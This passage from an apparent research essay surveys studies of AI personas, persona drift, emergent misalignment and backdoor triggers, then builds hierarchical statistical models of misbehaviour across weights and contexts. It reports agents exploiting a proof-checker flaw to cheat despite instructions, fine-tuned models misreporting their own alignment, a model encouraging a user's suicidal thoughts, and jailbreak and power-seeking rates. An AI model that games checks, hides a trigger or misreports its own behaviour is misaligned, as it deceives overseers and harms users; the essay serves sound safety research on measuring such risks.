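These experiments are good evidence that personas are more than a figure of speech. They don't measure how often a bad persona occurs in use, because the researchers set the strength of the feature by hand. A feature that makes 62% of answers misaligned at that strength might hardly ever be active in episodes with customers.

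Personas seem to share features, so the model does not appear to pick one from a set of separate characters. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), features that induce the Assistant's traits were active in about 82% of samples when a model was acting as the Assistant and in about 57% when it was playing another role. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes that a persona is a combination of many vectors, each active to some degree. On that view, a model can be partly in character, and calling a persona "good" or "bad" is a simplification.

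### How much does the context decide?

In one comparison, the system prompt affected models' value scores more than the choice of model did. *EigenBench* (2025) compares models' values by having them judge one another. It tested models from five companies, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, each with five system prompts (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in scores, and the choice of model for the other 21%. This split depends on which prompts and models were chosen, and more extreme prompts would have raised the prompt's share. The experiment also produced only one overall score for each combination, so it could not measure variation between runs.

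A model that acts as a taoist when told to is just following an instruction. In *The Assistant Axis*, a study of how playing a role affects harmful behavior, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) act out 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the activations. In all three, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default Assistant. The researchers named this direction the Assistant Axis. They found almost the same direction in models that had not yet been post-trained, where it separated helpful human types such as coaches from more mystical ones. This fits the claim that post-training selects and refines a character that was already available.

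When prompts told the models to play characters who would go along with harmful requests, 65% to 89% of responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the role. The team also gave models roles unrelated to the harmful request, asking an innocent question first and then the harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Moving away from the Assistant makes bad behavior possible but not certain, and the particular role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

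### Does the persona change during an episode?

Lu and colleagues next simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems people might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and writing, but drifted away from it in the therapy and philosophy conversations. All three models drifted this way, whichever of three other models played the user. In a separate case study, Llama 3.3 70B gradually left the Assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress, and ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts.

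The researchers concluded that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said and much less on where the model was before. The meaning of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous position. A user who is opening up to a therapist, for example, tends to send more and more personal messages, and the model may be responding afresh to each. If so, much of the drift comes from context determining the persona one message at a time, rather than from a persona that moves slowly and carries its past with it, as the word "drift" suggests. The two explanations can't be cleanly separated, because the user's messages are themselves responses to what the model said earlier.

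Fifteen turns is much shorter than the sessions agents now work through. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used three real sessions of 3,746 to 9,716 turns from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One involved programming, and the other two involved writing and document work. At various points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner, which typically means denying that it has a favorite.

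Seventeen of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Replacing the earlier part of a long session with a summary, as agent software often does to save space, did not reliably undo the effect. A reminder of about 80 tokens, stating the model's identity and giving an example of the expected format, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models.

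This result can be consistent with the finding that coding keeps a model in its Assistant persona, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked models to talk about themselves. A model could change how it talks about itself and still do its job properly. It is also unclear whether the change was drift. Some models had already shifted by the first turn of the programming session, and others shifted only after dozens of turns. All 23 models read the same sessions, which Claude had produced, so most of them were continuing another model's conversation. Some of the change was also harmless, such as naming Python as a favorite language. The study by Ding and colleagues is better evidence that a long working context affects how a model presents itself than that agents become dangerous after a few thousand turns.

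When a model talks to a copy of itself, no human or simulated user is leading it, which avoids one of these problems. In 2025 Anthropic reported that pairs of Claude Opus 4 copies, left to talk freely, tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to messages made up largely of symbols. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts the share of conversations that ended this way at more than 90%. This end point became known as the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Newer models still reach this state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached it in the first half of a dialogue and stayed there.

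Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in a more ordinary setting. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. The debates began with similar messages, then diverged according to which model was speaking. The average squared distance from a model's final messages to those of the most similar other model was between 1.5 and 4.1 times the spread of its own final messages around their average. Two groups with the same average and the same spread would give a ratio of 2, so the lower figures are only weak evidence of separation. The debates also diverged by model when no sides were assigned, so the debating roles did not cause the divergence. When two different models debated, Claude Haiku strongly shifted its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced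 by its partners.

This is good evidence that a model's manner can change a great deal over an episode with little outside prompting. Each copy's messages become part of the other's context, so the context keeps changing too, but the model has written almost all of it. The method can't show whether the model's aims have changed along with its style.

### Does the persona vary between runs of the same context?

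A language model has no hidden place to store a random choice. It computes everything it carries from one step to the next from its weights and the text so far, so two runs on the same context can diverge only through random token sampling. If a model playing 20 questions has never settled on an object, rerunning the end of the game could produce a different one, and the same might be true of the character it plays.

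A persona that varies between runs is sampling noise with lasting effects. If a model's first remark happens to be sarcastic, its next one is more likely to be sarcastic too. Reasoning models may be especially prone to this. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, it sometimes named another persona in its reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". Everything the model writes after those words depends on them. To distinguish a persona from ordinary noise, researchers would have to check whether unrelated kinds of misbehavior tend to occur in the same runs.

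The attractor studies give some evidence against large differences between runs. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates three times with different random seeds, the conversations ended similarly. The end points in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* also clustered by model across seeds. Chance apparently has little effect on the style in which these conversations end, but three repetitions could easily miss a persona that appears in only one run out of fifty.

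Other results show only that a model's answers are inconsistent, which can happen without a change of persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each resulting model the same 350 questions ten times. They found harmful answers to more of the questions when they counted the worst of the ten answers than when they counted only one, and correctly concluded that the models are harmful inconsistently. But a model that gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, purely at random, will give at least one in ten tries 89% of the time, so chance alone could explain the difference.

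Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to a direct test. They told models to play each of 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, asking each question ten times per persona with sampling randomness set low. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers to the same question under the same persona never differed by four or more points. They did for 2 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question after fine-tuning on secure code, and for 109 (3.6%) after fine-tuning on insecure code. The same weights can therefore give nearly opposite moral judgments in two runs of an identical prompt. However, the researchers measured each answer separately, so their results don't show whether a run that began with an unusual answer would have kept giving similarly unusual ones.

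### The DeepMind swarm

Copies of one model split more dramatically in an experiment that Google DeepMind researchers published in September 2026. They gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, and let them exchange messages and study one another's accepted proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system prompt forbade cheating, but one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Within about half an hour, the swarm had used the flaw to "solve" all 34 remaining problems.

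Nine agents cheated without hesitation, and five refused at first but cheated later. Another 24 resisted, for instance by warning the others, filing complaints or organizing a boycott. The remaining 62 never noticed anything. The same model may appear to have been honest in some runs and dishonest in others.

But differing histories could explain the whole split. The researchers had assigned each agent a mathematical persona, so even the starting contexts differed. The agents then worked on different problems, read different messages and came across different proofs. History clearly accounts for the 62 agents that never noticed the flaw, since they had no decision to make. Of the 38 that did notice, 14 cheated and 24 objected. Some of those that cheated were responding to what they had seen. One reasoned that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff", after other agents had cheated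 without being punished. Each problem also went permanently to whichever agent submitted a proof first, so an agent that watched the problems disappear had a growing incentive to cheat.

The five agents that changed their minds are evidence of change within an episode, but at least some of them had new information that could have prompted it. It is unclear whether the 24 objectors had seen the same information. The Next Web also reports that the behavior recurred in independent runs. This makes it unlikely that the first outbreak was a fluke, but it doesn't mean that the same agents would cheat each time. They should if their assigned personas determined who cheated, whereas the cheaters would differ between runs if it was chance. The experiment can't count as evidence that the persona varies under a fixed context until someone reruns a single agent many times from the moment it learned of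 the flaw.

### Is there always a persona?

Weckauff and colleagues found that different kinds of bad behavior sometimes don't occur together, although the persona selection model implies that they should, because it attributes them to one character. They showed each of their fine-tuned models a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned AI 96% to 100% of the time, which matched their behavior. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, yet judged by the worst of ten answers, they gave harmful responses to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

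When the insecure-code model was shown one of its harmful answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, it picked its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. The persona account could explain this, since a deceptive character would also claim to be aligned. But a preliminary analysis of activations found that harmful behavior and self-description lie along nearly unrelated directions in every model, which suggests that training can change one without changing the other. Under either explanation, asking a model whether it is misaligned is a poor way to find out.

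Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente found that models trained on insecure code gave much more extreme answers whichever persona they were playing. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. The researchers call this persona-model collapse, and think it may occur alongside a shift to a darker character. In one model, Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas also became less distinct. But fine-tuning on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%. Across four models, it reduced the consistency of repeated answers by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code. Much of the damage to consistency therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself rather than from harmful content.

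Another result is awkward for the persona account. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated their misalignment features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. A malicious character in the training text is therefore not enough. The persona account can perhaps accommodate this, since a story about a villain is not evidence about the Assistant in the way that an answer is.

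Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior their account explains. Their main concern is agency, which roughly means having preferences about the future and acting to bring them about. On what they call the operating system view, only the personas have agency, and the network runs them as a computer runs programs. On the shoggoth view, the opposite extreme, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The name comes from a horror-fiction monster that has become a popular image of AI. On the router view, which lies between these two, training has produced a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to show. The choice could serve a purpose that none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged.

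Their example of a router involves two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the 2024 Olympics. Bob honestly doesn't know the answer, so the user is misled even though no character lies. In this second case, mentioning the Olympics triggers the switch, and a search for dishonest personas would find nothing.

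Another persona could be playing the Assistant, and might distort the Assistant's behavior to serve its own goals. The network could also be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant later turns bad. In that case, no character would be planning the change, and testing the Assistant early in the story would not reveal it.

Marks and colleagues report observations that bear on this question but don't settle it. Outside the chat format, trained assistants mostly behave like plain text predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. If the network had strong goals of its own, they might show there. But in another test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and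 tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the same network before post-training gave heads and tails about equal probability.

The Assistant was not speaking in that message, yet its preferences affected the result. This could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The researchers expect that much more post-training could create agency that belongs to no persona, although in February 2026 they had not noticed their account becoming less useful as post-training grew. If such agency developed, a complete survey of a model's personas would miss it.

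## How is a context level added to the model?

To add a context level, the analyst puts one more random draw between the weights and the outcome of an episode. The two-level model goes straight from the weights to the outcome, with one misbehavior rate for every task. The three-level model has these steps:

1. Draw the weights, W. This happens once, because every copy in the fleet has the same weights.
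2. For each episode, draw a context, C, from the deployment distribution, which is the mix of contexts in which people use the model.
3. Draw the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a 1 is θ(W, C).

The misbehavior rate θ(W, C) now depends on the weights W and the context C. If it is the same in every context, the three-level model reduces to the two-level one.

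The draws represent different kinds of uncertainty. Training has already produced one set of weights, so the draw of W represents what the analyst doesn't know about them. The draw of C represents real variation in what users ask for. Sampling noise enters only at the last step. A persona that arises by chance partway through an episode also enters at that step, unless the analyst gives it its own variable.

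The model also assumes that the contexts don't depend on the weights. This is a simplification, since attackers look for contexts in which a particular model fails, and customers may stop giving a model the tasks it does badly.

Hierarchical models like this are common in statistics, and people already use them to test AI systems. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, describes a general framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analyzing AI evaluations with such models.

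### Why a trigger is an interaction

A trigger needs both the weights and the context. Training makes the weights sensitive to some feature, but nothing happens until a context with that feature arrives. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Suppose that model 1 deletes the security logs whenever it cleans up a disk, and model 2 does so whenever it moves a database:

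| Misbehavior rate | Disk cleanup | Database move |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 0% | 100% |

If the tasks are equally common, each model misbehaves half the time. The misbehavior rate on each task, averaged over the two models, is also one half. Knowing only the model or only the task therefore doesn't help us predict whether a run will include misbehavior, but knowing both lets us predict it perfectly.

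In general, the rate has four parts:

θ(W, C) = μ + a(W) + b(C) + g(W, C).

Here μ is the overall average. The term a(W) is how much worse than average these weights are across all contexts, and b(C) is how much worse than average this context is across all the weights training might have produced. The remaining interaction between weights and context is g(W, C). In the table, a and b are zero and g is plus or minus 50 percentage points.

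With the weights fixed, the middle level consists of b and g together. A task with a tempting shortcut may cause most models to misbehave, which would show up in b. A backdoor phrase affects only the model that learned it, so its effect is almost entirely in g. Chance details of training can create such an interaction. Dubiński and colleagues found that the same prompt was a trigger after some training runs but not others.

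### Why contexts are crossed with models

An analyst can separate b from g only by testing several models on the same tasks. The contexts are then crossed with the models, so every model is tested in every context. In a nested design, each context would belong to just one model, as a pupil belongs to one school.

*DEPART* (2026), a study of how models perform in different languages, has a crossed design, meaning that the same languages appear under every model. Each combination of model, benchmark and language produces one accuracy score. The analysis can therefore include one term for the language and another for its interaction with a particular model. A nested analysis would treat French for one model as unrelated to French for another.

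Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used the crossed structure in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* to study how much reliability engineers gain by running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. They treated the program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write to the same specification, and the input as a separate draw from the mix of inputs in use. They defined θ(x) as the share of programs that fail on input x.

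On a given input, two independently drawn programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this becomes

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the value expected if the programs failed independently. The second is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thus proved that programs' failures can be correlated even when the people who wrote different programs had no contact with each other.

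Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs, in which a randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail about 34 times in a million. They actually both fail 3,700 times in a million, because most of the failures are on the same two inputs. The Knight and Leveson experiment, which found this kind of joint failure in practice, also used a crossed design, running 27 programs on the same million test cases.

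Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) is an average over programs, so it keeps b but drops the interaction g. That suits their question, which is about different programs. Copies of one language model share their weights, so they all have the same g, and averaging over them doesn't remove it. A context that is harmless for models in general can therefore still make every copy of one model fail.

Crossing also helps in comparing models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that similar models tend to do well and badly on the same questions, so comparing two models question by question removes the part of the difficulty they share. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this typically reduces the standard error of the difference from about 6 percentage points to 4. An analysis that nested the questions within the models would lose this advantage.

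### Splitting the variance

Because Y is either 0 or 1, its total variance depends only on the average rate:

Var(Y) = μ(1 − μ).

The mechanism behind the misbehavior determines how this total divides between the levels. We find the division with the law of total variance, under which the variance of a quantity equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages.

Start by grouping episodes that have the same weights and the same context. Within such a group, Y is a biased coin flip with average θ and variance θ(1 − θ), so

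Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

Wang applies this step to test scores, calling the first term prediction noise and the second data noise. Now apply the law again to Var(θ), grouping the contexts by the weights that face them:

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + E[Var(θ | W)] + Var(E[θ | W]).

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is sampling noise. The second term, the middle level, is how much the rate varies between contexts for fixed weights, averaged over the weights that training might have produced. The third is how much the average rate varies between those possible weights. In the two-level model, the second term is zero.

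The same terms describe how closely two episodes are linked. If two episodes have the same weights and the same context, nothing connects them beyond their shared θ. Both go wrong with probability E[θ²], so their covariance is

E[θ²] − μ² = Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | W)] + Var(E[θ | W]).

If they share only the weights, and each draws its own context, then for given weights each goes wrong with probability E[θ | W]. The covariance is

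Var(E[θ | W]).

The middle level is the difference between these covariances. It measures how much more alike two episodes of the same model are when they also have the same context. Dividing it by the total variance gives the intraclass correlation by context, the share of variance that lies between contexts.

### Three ways to get 1 bad episode in 1,000

Three mechanisms with the same average rate show what this split can distinguish.

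- Mechanism A: there is a 1% chance that the weights are bad. Bad weights misbehave in 10% of episodes, whatever the context, and good weights never misbehave.
- Mechanism B: 1% of contexts contain a trigger. The model misbehaves in 10% of episodes with the trigger and in none without it.
- Mechanism C: every episode has a 0.1% chance of going wrong.

For mechanism B, θ is 0.1 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest. The average of θ² is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, and subtracting μ² leaves a variance between contexts of 0.000099. The total variance is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. The intraclass correlation by context is therefore 0.000099/0.000999, or about 0.099. Mechanism A has the same numbers, but its variance is between possible weights.

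| | A: bad weights | B: trigger | C: pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 0.000900 | 0.000900 | 0.000999 |
| Variance between contexts | 0 | 0.000099 | 0 |
| Variance between weights | 0.000099 | 0 | 0 |
| After one bad episode, chance that another on the same context is bad | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| After one bad episode, chance that another on a new context is bad | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

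Mechanism B looks like mechanism A when investigators rerun a bad episode on the same context, and like pure chance when they draw a new one. They need both kinds of rerun to tell the three apart.

A correlation of 0.099 may seem low for a model whose misbehavior all comes from 1% of contexts. It is low because 90% of the episodes in those contexts still go well. When the model misbehaves at rate q in a share τ of contexts and never elsewhere, the intraclass correlation is

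q(1 − τ)/(1 − τq),

which is close to q when the trigger is rare. So the correlation mainly reflects how strong the trigger is and tells us little about how common it is. The imaginary model that deletes logs in every disk cleanup has the same average rate as mechanism B, but its intraclass correlation is 1.

Misbehavior outside the trigger lowers the correlation even if the trigger stays the same. If the model in mechanism B also misbehaved at random in 0.1% of the contexts without the trigger, the average would roughly double and the correlation would fall to 0.049. So a low correlation is not good evidence that a model has no trigger.

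Mechanism B also assumes that the analyst knows the trigger exists. Suppose instead that there is only a 10% chance that training has left a trigger, which would appear in 10% of contexts and cause misbehavior in 10% of the episodes containing it. The average misbehavior rate is again 1 in 1,000, but the variance is 0.00009 between contexts and 0.000009 between weights, so a hidden trigger contributes to both levels. One bad episode would raise the risk on a new context from 0.1% to 1%, because the trigger must then exist.

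### What shape should θ have across contexts?

The analyst also has to choose the shape of the distribution of θ, because the average and the intraclass correlation don't fully specify it. That choice largely determines how many very dangerous contexts the model predicts.

The simplest choice is a two-point mixture, as in Mechanism B, with one misbehavior rate in contexts that contain the trigger and another everywhere else. This distribution has no tail beyond the trigger's rate, so if that rate is 10%, no context has a higher one.

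A beta distribution lets θ take any value between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give it an average of α/(α + β) and an intraclass correlation of 1/(α + β + 1). When α is very small, almost all contexts have rates extremely close to zero and a few have much higher ones. The beta distribution is convenient because it has simple formulas for the number of failures in repeated runs.

A logit-normal distribution starts from the log-odds of misbehavior, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and assumes that they follow a bell curve across contexts. This makes it easy to add effects for the model, the task and the wording, because they simply add up on the log-odds scale. The cost is that the average rate has no simple formula. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, on medical trials in which some patients receive treatment in groups, gives it as an integral. If the bell curve has center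 m and standard deviation s, the average is

E[θ] = ∫ φ(z) e^(m + sz)/(1 + e^(m + sz)) dz,

where φ is the standard bell curve. A computer can easily evaluate this.

The last option is a mixture with a spike at zero. Most contexts have a misbehavior rate of zero, and the rates in the rest follow a beta or another distribution. A trigger can therefore be stronger in some contexts than in others.

In the table below, all four have the same average as mechanism B, 0.001, and the same intraclass correlation, 0.099. In the spike mixture, 98.1% of contexts have no risk, and the risks of the others follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 18. The plain beta has α = 0.0091 and β = 9.08, and the logit-normal has m = −10.48 and s = 2.75.

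| Distribution of θ | Risk in the median context | Contexts that go wrong more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point mixture | 0 | None |
| Spike at zero plus beta | 0 | About 0.07 per million |
| Beta | Far below 1 in 10³⁰ | About 3 per million |
| Logit-normal | About 1 in 36,000 | About 70 per million |

The logit-normal predicts about 20 times as many of these very dangerous contexts as the beta. It also gives the typical context a small but real risk, while the beta gives it practically none.

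Analysts who use the logit-normal can easily report the wrong correlation, because some statistical packages give an intraclass correlation for the log-odds, s²/(s² + π²/3), instead of one for the outcomes. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes trials, warns against using the log-odds correlation in calculations that require the outcome correlation. For the logit-normal in the table, the correlation is 0.70 between log-odds but 0.099 between outcomes.

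#### Which shape fits the evidence?

The two-point mixture fits some planted backdoors well, such as the almost deterministic English-to-German trigger that Souly and colleagues tested. It fits conditional misalignment less well, because a trigger that spreads to related contexts does not produce misbehavior at a single rate. For example, the marine-themed questions that Dubiński and colleagues put to GPT-4o varied severalfold in how often they led to misaligned answers.

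There is good evidence that success rates for harmful requests follow a distribution shaped like the beta. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts to get several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, to comply with 159 harmful prompts. Success rates clustered near zero, as a beta distribution predicts. But the fit needed an extra parameter for the highest possible rate, because a standard beta extends to 1 and the observed rates often stopped at around 0.01 or 0.1. In those cases, a standard beta would predict dangerous contexts that don't exist.

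On any one prompt, the chance of having had no success after k attempts falls exponentially with k. Averaged over prompts, this chance falls much more slowly, because many prompts have success rates near zero and they make up a growing share of those yet to succeed. If the density of success rates θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b − 1), the average falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would only halve the share of prompts that had yet to succeed. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow this pattern, because every prompt succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed.

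The strongest evidence against relying on a bell curve is that it often underestimates misbehavior in the most dangerous contexts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest misbehavior rate among tens of thousands. In one forecast, they transformed each test query's misbehavior rate θ to −log(−log θ) and fitted a bell curve to the results. In the other, they used only the ten worst queries and extended the straight line that those should form under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. On requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the bell curve forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

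The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They tried to forecast how many system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using test sets in which none did. The bell curve's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of more than 10,000, and the line's by a factor of about 11. These system prompts weren't attacks, so the result is direct evidence about ordinary context effects, though a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

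This doesn't rule out the logit-normal, which uses a different scale and has the heaviest tail of the four in the table above. Its problem is that hundreds of ordinary contexts determine the center and width of the fitted bell curve, and the few contexts that matter most have little influence on it. If there is a separate group of trigger contexts, a single bell curve will tend to miss it.

The case for a spike at zero depends on how small a rate has to be before the analyst can ignore it. One answer without misbehavior is poor evidence that the rate is zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next token. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to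 each, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Even so, 82% of the requests never got a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B in 10,000 attempts. Some rates may be too small to matter in practice. For one request to Phi-4, the researchers estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so the true rate of harmful answers is rarely exactly zero. The spike at zero is therefore an approximation, and it is safe to use only if the neglected rate times the number of episodes is much less than one. A rate of 1 in a million looks like zero in 10,000 attempts, but it produces about 1,000 failures over a billion episodes.

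*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found large differences between prompts on several benchmarks. But on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, nearly all prompts led to the same refusal behavior, so a context level would add little to an analysis of that benchmark alone.

For unplanted triggers, the most sensible starting point is a mixture of very low failure rates in most contexts and a wide spread of higher rates in a few. This can represent both a sharp backdoor and the graded effects that Dubiński and colleagues found. The low rates should have their own parameter rather than be set to zero, because they may produce more failures than the trigger does.

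### What counts as one context?

All of these calculations depend on what the analyst counts as a single context, which can range from one exact string of text to a broad category such as "coding" or "chat". With broad categories, variation within a category looks like sampling noise, even when one feature of the input fully explains it.

If every task in mechanism B comes in 100 equally common wordings, the trigger could be one task in 100, in all its wordings. The intraclass correlation by task is then 0.099. If the trigger is instead one wording in 100 of every task, the correlation by wording is still 0.099, but the correlation by task is zero because every task has the same average rate of 0.1%. An analyst who recorded only the task would then conclude that the failures were pure chance.

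Small changes in wording can matter this much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was worded as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" Of the 25 versions, this was the most likely to get a harmful answer, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

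One solution is to use both levels, with wordings nested within tasks. Unlike tasks and models, a wording belongs to only one task. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to changes in their prompts, splits the variance of a model's scores into a part for the question, a part for its wording and a part for differences between runs. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) has the same structure, in the form

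outcome = average + task effect + wording effect + noise.

Putting the first three terms on the log-odds scale and treating the outcome as a random draw gives a logit-normal model with two layers of context. If each wording is run only once, the estimated wording effect also includes sampling noise. *Brittlebench* therefore treats its main estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

A model with random wording effects assumes that the wordings are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results the analyst has no reason to expect one to be worse than another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) accepts prompts as variants of one another only if they keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. This rule is also useful for triggers, because the Python-string instruction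 that brought out misaligned answers in GPT-4o changed only the answer format. Treating it as just another wording would have hidden its effect in the average across wordings. If the analyst already suspects that a feature matters, it should have its own term in the model.

The definition of a context also affects what we can conclude from a successful forecast. Angell and colleagues used the risks of 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the 70% closely resembled some in the 30%. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests much more than forecasts for new kinds of request.

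Long episodes are also difficult because part of the context doesn't exist when they start. The full context includes every message the model receives, and users and tools respond to what the model has already done. Littlewood and colleagues faced a similar problem with a nuclear reactor's safety system, which reads a series of measurements while an emergency develops. They treated the whole series as one input. That works if the system's actions don't alter the series, which is rarely true of an agent working on someone's computer.

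For an agent, the analyst can instead define C as everything fixed before the first token, including the system prompt, the task, the files and tools, and how the user and the software will respond to each possible action. Any differences between runs with the same C then count as sampling noise. The analyst can also define the context as everything up to some point partway through an episode, but this gives only the risk from that point on, when the model may already have written something that makes misbehavior much more likely.

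No single definition of a context suits every purpose. For a fleet, a reasonable choice is the unit that repeats or changes as a block, such as one customer's system prompt together with a type of task. If that customer doubles its use of the model, everything in that block becomes more common. Variations in wording can then go in a lower level, where the analyst can check whether they matter.

### When can the analyst leave the level out?

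If only the expected number of incidents matters, and the deployment distribution is known and stable, the context level adds nothing. The expected number of bad episodes among N is

N × E[θ],

because expected values add up even when the episodes are correlated. All three mechanisms predict 1,000 bad episodes in a million. If testers draw their contexts from the deployment distribution, they can estimate the average directly from the share of episodes that go wrong, without knowing what caused them. A company that faces the same modest cost for each incident may need nothing more.

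Both conditions are hard to meet. If a new customer raises the share of contexts with the trigger from 1% to 5%, mechanism B will produce 5 bad episodes in 1,000, while mechanism C will still produce 1. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability always depends on the environment it runs in. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same distribution and did not study the effect of a shift. That is a reasonable way to test a forecast, but new customers, new tools and attackers can change the mix of queries after a model's release.

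The expected number of incidents is also not enough to judge the risk when harm grows faster than the number of incidents. A thousand corrupted files spread over a thousand companies may be a nuisance to each, but a thousand in one hospital could stop it from treating patients.

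## How should persona enter the model?

Persona can enter the model as a hidden variable, K, that comes between the context and the behavior. K is worth including when it links several things that happen in the same episode. An analyst who only needs to know how often episodes go wrong can usually leave it out.

The three-level model draws the outcome directly from the misbehavior rate θ(W, C). A persona variable splits that step in two. The model takes on persona K with probability P(K | W, C), then misbehaves with probability P(Y = 1 | K, C). Adding up over all the personas gives the misbehavior rate again:

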